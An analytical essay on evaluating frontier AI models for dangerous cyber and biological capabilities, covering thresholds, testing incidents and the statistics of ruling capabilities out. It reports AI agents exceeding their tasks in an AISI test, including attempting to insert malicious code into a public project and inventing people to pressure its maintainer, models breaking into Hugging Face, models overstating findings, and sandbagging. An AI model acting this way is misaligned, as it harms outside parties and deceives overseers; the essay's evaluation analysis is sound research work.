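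Mythos had a large effect on American policy. The Trump administration had abolished earlier security reviews of AI as too burdensome. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the White House began to reconsider after Anthropic announced the model, arranged voluntary tests by the government's testing centre (now CAISI) and weighed mandatory government reviews. In June 2026 the government issued Executive Order 14409, with its classified cyber benchmark, and a directive on Anthropic's models.

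### OpenAI's Critical finding

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached OpenAI's Critical level. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems on its own, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

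By September 1, OpenAI had concluded that Astra meets the threshold, the first of its models to do so (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Besides the results on known flaws, OpenAI cited assessments in which experts directed Astra at a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In both, the model found previously unknown flaws and combined them into working attacks.

This evidence is impressive, but it matches the definition only loosely. The first condition requires success against "many" critical systems, and the published account of the expert assessments covers a browser and an operating system. Irregular found that Astra could consistently exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but not in fully hardened ones. The expert assessments and Irregular's finding could both be correct, because the threshold does not specify how well defended a "hardened" target has to be. AISI later judged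 that its Zero Energy results supported OpenAI's conclusion. Those results relate mainly to the second condition, since the models had to find their own way through a whole network.

OpenAI requires adequate safeguards for a model rated High before deploying it. For a model rated Critical, the higher level, it also requires them during development, whether or not it plans a release. In August, OpenAI stopped internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model with tools.

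OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that its largest planned training run of this kind remained on hold. OpenAI restarted it on August 28. Staff are expected to pause the monitored activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. The monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing as the activity it covers.

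OpenAI released the model on September 3 as GPT-6 Astra, but at first offered its advanced cyber abilities only to a small group of testers. When the company tested attempts to bypass the model's safety training, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other filters may catch some of the remaining 8.5%.

Only 27 days passed between OpenAI's first warning and the release. AISI published its Zero Energy results on December 1, almost three months after the public gained access to the model. A regulator that wants outside tests to influence a release would have to arrange them before the developer sees any sign of danger.

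### Removing cyber material from an open-weight model

OpenAI restricted Astra's cyber abilities to chosen users. A developer that publishes its model's weights can't do this, so it has more reason to limit what the model learns.

The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) reports that Moonshot removed material on cyber attacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%.

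Moonshot's choice therefore lowered the model's score by 9.5 points, about a sixth of what it would otherwise have gained over its predecessor. The remaining gain of 48 points probably came mostly from better programming and reasoning, as we would expect if AISI is right that cyber ability is a by-product of such improvements. The total score doesn't show which tasks the model failed because of Moonshot's choice. If they were the ones that matter most to attackers, the choice reduced the danger by more than the 9.5-point drop suggests.

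Filtering the training data has an advantage over teaching a model to refuse, because a user who removes the refusals from a downloaded model still doesn't get the missing knowledge, though they may be able to train the model on it. In October 2026 AISI reported that filtering worked well for open-weight protein models but might not survive further training. Nobody has shown that the same is true of cyber skills. A regulator could find out by training the released model on the missing material and testing it again. Until then, it would be unwise to treat 81% as the most that an attacker could get out of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

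Even the predecessor, Kimi K3, was capable of some attacks. AISI and its American counterpart tested it on a simulated network in July 2026. It reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5. According to TechInformed, the agencies concluded that Kimi K3 could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" if someone directed it and gave it initial access. AISI had used almost the same words about Mythos Preview in April, when Anthropic was withholding that model from the public.

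AISI found that recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. A regulator can use this gap to estimate roughly when an ability will become available to everyone, although AISI cautions that open-weight models may take longer to match the most recent jumps in ability. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is public, which creates what AISI calls "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", as The Decoder reports.

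### When a test becomes an attack

A realistic cyber test can itself cause harm. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in July 2026 in which AI agents attacked real people and organisations on the internet. AISI ran a challenge 122 times with seven models, and in 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions outside their task. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that only human vigilance had prevented it in several cases.

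AISI had given the agents internet access on purpose, because real attackers have it, so the agents had not broken out of their test environment. AISI had also turned off the developers' filters to measure the models' full ability. In some runs, faulty instructions made the agents believe they could not solve the task as intended, but agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions. Nobody had told them to leave outsiders alone. The activity began on July 25. Nobody was watching the test as it ran, so the activity continued until AISI's general security monitoring detected it on July 28. Staff then stopped all the runs within an hour.

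Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs, but this is not a reliable estimate of how often it would overstep elsewhere. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent. That agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent. AISI also can't tell when the agents understood that their targets were real.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. On October 1, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that AISI could resume most of its testing after three changes. AISI tightened its controls on internet access, which staff must now justify rather than grant by default. It added monitoring that can flag or block an agent's actions during a test. It also reconsidered its test design, assuming that a capable model may try to go beyond its task.

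Other testers had similar accidents. OpenAI describes a test run by Irregular in which the fictional target happened to have the same name as a real website. The test environment was connected to the internet by mistake, and the model attacked the real site. According to the radio station WDEZ, Anthropic disclosed three incidents on July 30 and paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models for several weeks.

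In all these cases the developers and testers investigated themselves and decided when to resume testing. The Next Web's *Anthropic has resumed the tests in which its models attacked real companies* points out that no independent regulator checks whether a test environment is safe. A regulator that requires realistic cyber tests should probably do these checks, since its rules would increase the number of such tests. It should also ask what internet access the model had, because a model with restricted access may score lower than one that can download whatever it needs.

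Testing would be safer if evaluators could predict which models will stay within their task, but the evidence on GPT-6 Astra is mixed. OpenAI built a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, which gave models very hard tasks and a tempting opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of cases, and Astra never did. In September, however, AISI reported that Astra attacked software suppliers without permission more often in its simulations than earlier OpenAI models had. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) now warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. It would be safer for evaluators to base their containment plans on the worse result.

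### What attackers are doing with AI

The attacks seen in practice are less sophisticated than the test results might suggest. On November 24, 2026, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026) describes the agency's assessment that attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial models. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

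This doesn't mean that the tests exaggerate what models can do. AISI tests the best models with their safeguards off, while most attackers have weaker models or have to get past the safeguards. Attackers don't need unknown flaws while many organisations leave known ones unrepaired, and the NCSC may be least likely to notice the most skilful attacks.

The comparison matters for where a regulator sets its threshold. OpenAI's Critical level concerns well-defended targets and new methods, but the rise the NCSC describes is in the number of familiar attacks. OpenAI's High level fits these attacks better, because it covers models that remove bottlenecks that limit how many attacks people can carry out. A regulator that acted only when a model could defeat the best defences would miss much of the harm to organisations with poor ones. Evaluators could therefore measure how many ordinary, weakly defended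 systems a model can break into for a given sum of money, as well as the hardest system it can defeat.

### The same skill in defenders' hands

Defenders already have AI tools from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft that find or repair flaws in software. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. CSIS concludes that policy should make sure defenders can use these models before attackers can, and should not restrict the models too heavily.

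Restrictions also hinder defenders. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged its limits on Astra would block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix weaknesses. A rule that banned every model above a cyber capability threshold would take the best tools away from the people repairing software, while attackers could still use the open-weight models already in circulation.

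These drawbacks are a reason to give defenders access rather than to raise the threshold. When a model crosses the threshold, that could trigger a period of restricted access, in which the developer offers the model's cyber abilities first to people who maintain important software. This period is probably useful only until open-weight models gain the same ability. If that takes about five months, defenders have about five months to find the flaws, repair them and get users to install the repairs. Large software companies may manage this, but a hospital or a small business that is slow to update its computers may not.

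This approach also depends on keeping attackers out of the restricted group. The NCSC has observed the resale of model access, which shows that access controls can fail. A regulator could require developers to check who their users are and to watch for resale. The regulator would also need to know how quickly defenders are fixing the flaws that models find, which no test of the model can measure.

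## Testing whether a model can invent something new

Most of the tests described so far measure whether a model can help people do things experts already know how to do. OpenAI's and Anthropic's higher thresholds also cover weapons that nobody has made. A model could give beginners excellent help with established procedures and still be unable to design such a weapon, so uplift tests mostly don't measure this ability.

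Evaluators can partly test for invention in software by letting a model attack a real program and seeing whether it finds a flaw that nobody has reported. In biology and chemistry, experts can only judge whether an idea for a new weapon looks plausible, because they have no known answer to compare it with. Building the weapon would show whether it works, but would also create the danger that the test was meant to prevent. Even a successful test on paper would leave the evaluators with a new weapon design to keep secret.

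Testing models on harmless science involves some of the same difficulties. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude For Bioinformatics With BioMysteryBench* points out that biologists can approach a research question in many valid ways, depending on their skills, resources and taste. This helps explain why no test of AI agents in science has become as standard as the leading test in software engineering.

Evaluators use harmless research as a proxy for dangerous research, and they need a way to judge whether a model's new idea is good. They can pick a question whose answer scientists have found but not yet published, so the model can't have read it. They can pick a problem where a computer can score any solution, however unusual. They can also ask specialists to judge the idea, or test it in a laboratory.

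OpenAI and Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, tested GPT-5 in the laboratory by having it improve the efficiency of molecular cloning, a routine way of copying pieces of DNA. Over several rounds of experiments, the model introduced a mechanism that OpenAI describes as novel, and efficiency rose 79-fold. This is good evidence that a model can contribute something new that works in the laboratory. But the model started from a procedure that already worked, had a single number to improve, and could learn from the results of each round.

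### The biology tests of GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, 2026, and rated it High but not Critical for biology and chemistry. The Critical level includes the ability to help an expert develop a dangerous new threat. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, separates the tests for the High level from those for Critical. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes the system card's descriptions of several exploratory tests of research ability.

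One test, Bio-Probe, measures whether a model can predict the result of an experiment. OpenAI collected 21 results that seven academics had obtained in 2025 or 2026 and not yet shared publicly. The model receives the background and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. A scientist who can predict results well can skip experiments that are likely to fail.

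The set is so small that, if each result settles one yes-or-no hypothesis, a model that guessed by tossing a coin would get 14 or more right about 9% of the time. A score of 14 would therefore be weak evidence of skill. A model that always predicted success would also get 14 if two thirds of the hypotheses were true. People also supplied the hypotheses, so Bio-Probe measures how well a model judges ideas rather than whether it can come up with them.

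EUREKA-Bench comes closer to testing invention. The model has to devise and implement a new method for a prediction task in computational biology, such as predicting what an enzyme does, how stable a protein is or which bacteria a virus can infect. OpenAI measures how accurately the method predicts results that the model hasn't seen, and grades its novelty separately. Separate grades are sensible, since a model can easily do well on one and badly on the other, for example by using an accurate method from a textbook. OpenAI runs the test because open-ended creativity could lead to dangerous lines of research that are hard to foresee.

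Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, used a simulation to test how much of a laboratory project the model could run alone. The model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and design a two-stage check of its first findings, work that would take several weeks in a real laboratory. It had to design the experiments, operate instruments, handle samples, recover from mistakes and interpret the data, all without human guidance once a run had started. The simulation assumed an advanced, well-equipped facility and could include only the kinds of failure its designers thought of.

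OpenAI has not yet decided what result on the Sequitur test would be concerning. A regulator could use the test to follow progress from one model to the next, but it can't base a release decision on the score without agreement on which scores are concerning.

OpenAI also tested directly whether the model could come up with dangerous ideas. Two leading experts in pandemic science worked in a secure setting with a "railfree" version of the model, which lacked the usual biological safeguards. They used short, open-ended prompts to imitate an adversary who lacked specialist knowledge and was looking for an idea to pursue. They reported that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into new threats. OpenAI did not publish the findings behind this conclusion, which could be dangerous.

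That verdict is reassuring about the adversary the experts imitated. It is weaker evidence about a team of trained biologists, who would ask the model better questions and recognise a promising answer. Such a team is more relevant because OpenAI's Critical level concerns help for experts. The result also depends heavily on what the judges thought to try, since there were only two of them.

In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the system card, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the scores as a slight decline on the High-level biology tests and a small net gain on the Critical-level ones. Mowshowitz doubts the model deserves a Critical rating in biology but is not confident, partly because a model that recognises a test might deliberately underperform.

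SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an outside assessment, also found little overall change, describing mixed changes "rather than a distinct step change in biological capabilities". The model scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, roughly three points more than GPT-6 Astra and far above the experts' average. But it did worse than its predecessor on World-Class Biology, which tests highly specialised knowledge closer to what a developer of new weapons would need.

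SecureBio also used a test called ReproBAIT to measure whether the model could rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers describing them, the ability that AISI had begun to worry about. The railfree version scored between 77.9% and 106.6%, depending on the tool, and in some cases exceeded the published results. Rebuilding a tool is not invention, because its creators have already shown that it can work, but a model that does better than the original has gone a little beyond copying.

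SecureBio received access on October 26 and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the release. Eighteen days is enough time to run question sets and computer-based tasks, but far too little for a laboratory study of whether the model can develop something new.

### Tests in AI research

AI research is convenient for testing originality because the experiments run on computers and finish quickly. The results so far depend on which part of the research the model does.

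*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments for eight open-ended research tasks and drew conclusions from the results. The same coding agent always ran the experiments, so the score reflected the model's judgement more than its programming skill. Opus 5.5 used computing for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts. That efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

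Models did much worse when they had to come up with the central idea. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI (2026) asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their findings in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but still did not fully solve the task, even though they already knew of the human method.

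The newer models also show how quickly such a test becomes unreliable. Once a method is public, later models may learn it in training, so evaluators can no longer tell whether a model invented the method or remembered it. To repeat the test every year, a regulator would need a steady supply of good unpublished research.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents on two unpublished research questions and had the original researchers judge the work. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers rejected both results. Two questions are too few to estimate how often agents would fail, and researchers who have already answered a question may judge a different answer strictly.

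These findings are compatible, because a model may be excellent at choosing the next experiment towards a goal someone else has set but poor at finding a new approach or recognising when its evidence is too weak. If the trend in *TasteVal* continued, experimental efficiency would have more than doubled between the July study and the end of the year, so a failure in July is only weak evidence about the best models in December.

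### Why mathematics is ahead of biology

Models have already contributed to major discoveries in mathematics. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found the proof with Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's model scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems, and had already helped solve open problems.

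A regulator would therefore be wrong to assume that models can only rearrange what people already know. But OpenAI observes that progress has been most visible in mathematics, theoretical physics and theoretical computer science, where people can check ideas rigorously without physical experiments. Being able to check answers lets a developer automatically reward a model for each correct one during training. It also lets the model easily try many approaches to a new problem and discard the ones that fail.

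A biologist may wait weeks to learn whether an idea works, and the result may be unclear. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a test of 100 routine tasks because ordinary laboratory work involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. Tests built from the charts and images in scientific papers can leave out these difficulties, since researchers choose their clearest results for publication.

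A disputed discovery illustrates the difference. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents, searching DNA databases for 21 hours, had found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted to edit genes. As of early October nobody knew what the system did. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that the discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic says it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot see them.

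The enzyme system may well be real and important, but a regulator still needs to know how much of the discovery came from the model. The same is true of the Riemann proof, since Alpöge guided the approach for much of the way. The proof's correctness does not depend on who had the idea, but judging a model's ability requires records of what people told it and what material it had seen. In *Quo Vadis?*, a survey of AI in science, Jedlička (2026) argues that the scientist's role can now consist largely of setting the goal, prompting the system and supervising it. It is hard to tell from the finished result how much skill that role takes.

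If ease of checking matters this much, original weapons research is likely to appear first in cyber security, where an attack works or fails within minutes. GPT-6 Astra's discovery of unknown software flaws fits this pattern. In biology, such research is likely to appear first in tasks that a computer can score, such as those in EUREKA-Bench, and later in work that needs repeated experiments. A regulator could use this expected order to decide which tests to run most often.

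### Anthropic's threshold for new weapons

In May 2026 Anthropic rewrote its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". The current threshold is about whether a model can replace scarce specialists. An older one, from March 2025, was about uplift for state programmes.

To measure uplift, evaluators need one team with the model and a comparable team without it, and few teams of that quality are available. To measure substitution, they can test whether a capable team can use the model in place of a specialist in a harmless field. The threshold also covers every step from design to use, including checking that the design works, so a model that produced good ideas but could not help a team verify them would not meet it.

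Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) acknowledges that the company can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic relies instead on written arguments. It publishes Risk Reports that describe what its models can do, how they might cause harm and which protections are in place, and give an overall judgement of the risk. It removes some sensitive details and aims to have outside experts review the reports.

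A written argument is a better way than a pass mark to judge whether a model can develop new weapons, because no single test comes close to answering that question. It also gives the company more freedom to reach the conclusion it prefers. Anthropic accepts that organisations may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. A regulator reading Anthropic's argument could ask which test results would have led the company to the opposite conclusion. If the argument contains no answer, the tests probably had little influence on the judgement.

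For its separate threshold on automated research, Anthropic tests only AI research and not yet weapons development. It says AI research probably suits current models better and is easier to assess. It also says faster AI research could make all the other threats develop very quickly. This approach assumes that models will become good at AI research before they become good at developing weapons. Their record in mathematics and computing supports that assumption, but a model unusually strong in, say, drone engineering could go unnoticed, because the chemical and biological thresholds would not cover it either.

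### From harmless research to a dangerous technology

Suppose a model repeatedly invents useful enzymes for the detergent maker. To conclude that the same model could bring about a new weapon, a regulator has to accept five more claims:

- the model's ability carries over to the dangerous field;
- the people using it can find out which of its designs work;
- they have the practical skill to make them;
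- they can get the materials and equipment;
- they can finish before somebody stops them.

The ability to do original research may carry over from harmless fields to dangerous ones because the knowledge is dual use. But models' abilities are uneven even within one field, as the contrast between *TasteVal* and Epoch AI's study shows, and the pandemic experts found GPT-6.2 Astra weak at the kind of idea that would matter. Evaluators can reduce this doubt by testing a model's original research in several unrelated harmless fields. If it did about equally well in all of them, it would be less likely to do much worse in the dangerous field.

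Most new designs fail, so a developer has to test them. In the project with bacterial viruses that CSIS describes, only about one design in 20 worked, and it took laboratory screening to find out which. A detergent maker can test a product on a greasy cloth, but somebody developing a weapon of mass harm can't test it openly, and testing in secret may attract attention. This seems to be the strongest of the five objections, because it applies even to skilled and wealthy groups. It weakens as models get better at prediction. If the share of designs that work rose from one in 20 to one in four, a laboratory would need to make about four designs per success on average, instead of 20. Bio-Probe is therefore more relevant to weapons than its harmless questions suggest.

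The laboratory trial with novices showed that a lack of tacit knowledge is a serious obstacle for beginners. It is a much smaller obstacle for a team of recent PhDs, who already have most of the practical skill and may lack only the specialist's judgement. Laboratory robots could reduce it further, and the robot that assembled DNA from a model's code is an early sign of this. The Sequitur test may eventually show how well a model can operate such equipment, although success in a simulation would still need to be confirmed in a real laboratory.

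A model cannot supply materials, and testing it on harmless research does not measure how hard they are to get. The Sequitur test assumed an advanced facility, so even a perfect score would not answer this question. The relevant evidence comes from suppliers, customs officers and intelligence services. It may show that most individuals and small groups could not get the materials, though some states might.

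Time is an obstacle because a model can speed up thinking but not the growth of cells. Suppose the detergent maker's project takes 24 months, half of it spent on experiments and half on hiring, ordering and building. If the 2.3-fold efficiency from *TasteVal* carried over to the laboratory, the experiments would take about five months instead of 12. That would shorten the project usefully, but it would still take about 17 months. A longer project also gives the authorities more chances to notice it, though this helps less against a state working on its own territory.

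Strong results in harmless research don't establish that a dangerous project would succeed, because that conclusion depends on all five claims being true. For illustration, if a regulator considers each claim 80% likely, given that the ones before it hold, the chance that all five hold is about 33%.

However, which claims matter depends on the decision. Anthropic defines its threshold for a well-funded and well-trained team. If the regulator therefore treats practical skill and materials as certain, the same figures give about 51%. A developer can't use beginners' likely failure in the laboratory or the scarcity of materials to argue that its model is below such a threshold. Those facts reduce the risk from the model but not its capability, so they belong in the estimate of how likely an attack is.

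Poor results in harmless research also don't rule out that a model could help an expert develop a dangerous technology. An expert who already has a new idea might need a model only to plan experiments, write software and work out why a design failed, and the models with poor results have done well at those tasks. To rule out this kind of help, evaluators would have to test the model together with experts who bring their own ideas, on a harmless problem that none of them has solved.

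## Judging what the test results show

A success on a test is more informative than a failure. A model that breaks into a test network even once has shown that it can break into that network, however often it failed before, while a model that never succeeds may have failed only because it had poor software or too little time.

Evaluators can establish that a model has a capability from one successful run, mostly by reading the record and checking that the model did not cheat or remember the answer. It is harder to establish that a model lacks a capability, because evaluators would have to know that it would also have failed every better test that nobody ran.

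NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026), a plan by a group of evaluators from China, the EU, the UK and the US, sets two conditions for using a low score to help rule out a capability. The test must have been sensitive enough that a model with the capability would probably have done well, and the evaluators must have adequately elicited the model's ability.

Evaluators can partly check a test's sensitivity by giving it to people who have the skill it measures. Experts averaged only about 22% on the Virology Capabilities Test, so a score of 22% is not evidence that a model knows less than a virologist.

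### Why a capable model can fail

The software around a model can greatly change its score. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, give the example of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. On a test called CyberSecEval 2, it at first exploited only 5% of software flaws of a common type. Researchers on another project, Naptime, then gave it better supporting software, and it exploited 71% of the flaws at the first attempt and all of them when it could try several times.

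This result covers only an old model and one type of flaw. Newer models may depend less on supporting software, because developers train them to use tools and work through long tasks. Smaller choices also matter. NTI points out that running a model at "high" reasoning effort instead of "max" can change its score, and that evaluators do not always report the setting.

A near miss deserves more attention than a complete failure, because a model that can almost do each part of a task might learn the rest from documents a user supplies, without further training. A regulator should therefore ask how far the model got as well as whether it finished.

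A model might also fail a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. It might do this if training had given it a goal that a high score would obstruct and it recognised that it was being tested. Evaluators can train the model further on the task, which may bring out a hidden skill if people can supply good examples. Barnett and Thiergart object that this will not work for abilities beyond those of humans, because nobody can supply the examples.

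Repeating the test does not rule out that a model is hiding a skill, since the model can hide it every time. A regulator could instead compare the model's scores on dangerous tasks with its scores on harmless tasks that need the same skills. A large unexplained difference would be a reason to investigate, though it would not prove that the model had underperformed deliberately.

### What 60 failures can show

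Even a well-elicited model that is trying its best may fail by chance. Suppose evaluators give a model 60 independent attempts at a task and it fails every time. If its true chance of success on each attempt is p, the chance of 60 failures in a row is (1 − p)⁶⁰. The usual 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

The result is therefore compatible with any success rate from zero to about 5%. The upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of attempts, if none succeed. To lower it to 1%, evaluators would need about 300 attempts without a success, and to lower it to 0.1%, about 3,000.

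These limits matter because users may try far more often than evaluators do:

| True success rate per attempt | Chance that all 60 test attempts fail | Chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts by users |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 55% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 94% | 63% |

A model that succeeds on average once in a hundred attempts would more likely than not fail all 60 attempts in a test, but a group of users who made 1,000 attempts between them would almost certainly succeed at least once.

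The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, and they rarely are. Evaluators might run six tasks ten times each, with the same instructions and tools. If a necessary tool is missing, all 60 attempts fail for the same reason. In the extreme case, where the ten runs of a task always have the same outcome, the evaluators have only six independent observations, and the upper limit rises from 5% to 39%. The limit also applies only to the set-up they tested, and an attacker may have a better one.

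*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that evaluators typically send a model hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. Rare failures can therefore appear after release even if users ask the same kinds of question as the evaluators did.

Most of those billions of queries are harmless, so the danger depends on how many attempts come from people who want to cause harm. These people also have to recognise when an attempt has succeeded, which is much quicker in a cyber attack than in a laboratory. Frequent attempts therefore probably add much more to the danger in cyber security than in biology.

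### What evaluations can and cannot establish

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can establish a lower limit on what a model can do but never an upper limit. They think more thorough testing will not solve this as long as evaluators judge ability from behaviour, because some untried combination of training, software and instructions might always get better results from the model.

They are more hopeful about testing for misuse by people, because evaluators then only have to be better than attackers at drawing out the model's abilities. Evaluators can gain an advantage by working with versions of the model that have no safety training, or by training the model further on the dangerous skill.

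That advantage lasts only while attackers lack the same access. If someone steals the model's weights, or the developer publishes them, attackers can do whatever the evaluators did. A conclusion that a model is safe from misuse may therefore depend on the developer's computer security, which a capability test does not examine. Barnett and Thiergart think that evaluators can probably outperform amateurs but may not match a state's resources and specialists.

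They see no comparable solution for a model acting on its own, because it might use abilities that no evaluator has found. Evaluators may also fail to think of a danger. For example, a language model also trained on genetic data might identify a biological threat that people have missed.

A regulator seldom needs certainty about what a model can't do, though Barnett and Thiergart are strictly right that tests can't establish an upper limit on its abilities. If several skilled teams with full access to a model spend months trying to get a capability out of it and all fail, a beginner with ordinary access is unlikely to do better. Their failures are weaker evidence about what a state could do, and weaker still if the model might be hiding its abilities.

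The proposal that developers declare and justify their assumptions follows from these limits. Barnett and Thiergart list three assumptions behind any claim that an existing model lacks a dangerous capability:

- the evaluators have considered every relevant way in which the model could cause harm;
- a model that fails the proxy task would also fail the dangerous one;
- the evaluators have adequately elicited the model's abilities.

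They list seven more for claims about future models. One is that evaluators are tracking everything that makes models more capable, including better data, better methods and more computation. Another is that their forecasts are accurate, although no developer yet has a track record that shows this. A regulator needs these seven only if it uses today's results to decide whether further development is safe.

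Barnett and Thiergart believe that developers cannot currently justify many of the assumptions. If they are right, the proposal to stop development when the justifications are inadequate would, taken literally, halt much of today's most advanced AI work.

A regulator that rejects this consequence can still require the developer to list its assumptions. The developer would then claim that the model cannot help a beginner make a weapon if, say, three listed assumptions are true, and critics would know what to challenge. For example, a developer might assume that no beginner will use specialised biological software. An expert who knows that such software has become easy to use can dispute that assumption without rerunning the whole test.

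Barnett and Thiergart also suggest having outsiders test a model first, with the same access as the developer's staff. The developer would then run its tests, and the outsiders would review them and follow up. This order lets the outsiders form a view before they see the developer's conclusion.

### Early warning from imperfect tests

A lower limit on an AI's abilities can still be useful if it rises soon enough to warn people. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a mathematical model of when that would happen.

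One approach places every danger on a single scale, for example from 0 to 10, and orders the tests along it. Each part of the scale has a detection rate, which reflects how good the tests there are. The approach assumes that a test for a danger the AI system can't yet pose always comes back negative. The evaluators' estimate is the highest level of danger that any test has detected, so it can equal the true level but never exceed it.

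If the detection rate is a constant k, and the system has passed the danger threshold by a distance d, the chance that the tests have missed this is:

chance of a miss = e^(−k × d)

With a detection rate of 2, the tests have a 14% chance of missing a system that is one point past the threshold and a 2% chance of missing one that is two points past it. With a rate of 0.5, the chances of missing them are 61% and 37%. Even the weaker tests are therefore likely to detect the danger eventually, but only if evaluators keep testing at higher levels.

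Bova and colleagues first compared these two sets of tests using a threshold of level 5. They then reduced the detection rate to 0.1 for levels above 6, as might happen if nobody had paid for harder tests. Finally, they moved the threshold above level 6, where the tests were now weak.

| Tests | Chance of never detecting the crossing, stronger tests | Chance of never detecting the crossing, weaker tests |
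|---|---|---|
| Equally good at every level | Almost zero | Just under 10% |
| Much poorer above level 6 | About 10% | About 40% |
| Much poorer above level 6, with a higher threshold | More than 80% | More than 80% |

These results show two ways early warning can fail. Estimates of danger can quickly fall behind the actual danger once models pass the levels that the tests cover well. Detection can also come late if evaluators concentrate on levels below the threshold and neglect those above it. But if they concentrate only on the highest levels, nobody sees the danger approaching and governments have no time to prepare. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the budget between tests near the current level and harder ones.

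Some of the causes they identify are commercial. Competition leaves developers little time for testing. A developer facing a deadline may dismiss the first warning as a false alarm, then run new tests mainly to justify dismissing it. A developer might also report only the danger that remains after adding safeguards, so the model's underlying ability seems lower than it is.

The percentages are illustrations, not estimates of how often real tests miss a danger. Bova and colleagues found it hard to work out detection rates from two published sets of evaluations. They acknowledge that their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. Real capabilities do not fit on one scale, and real tests sometimes raise false alarms. If more capable models are also better at hiding their abilities, tests may become less sensitive when they matter most.

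Both sides accept that tests give only a lower limit on a model's abilities. They disagree about whether dangerous abilities develop gradually enough, and in a regular enough order, for evaluators to track them. The cyber tests support a middle position. Over several months, models got further through AISI's simulated networks before any of them finished. This gave AISI a warning, but the models improved faster than it had forecast.

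### When a developer cannot rule a capability out

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 without knowing whether the model had crossed the company's threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company "could not rule out the need" for its stricter protections, known as ASL-3, so it applied them as a precaution.

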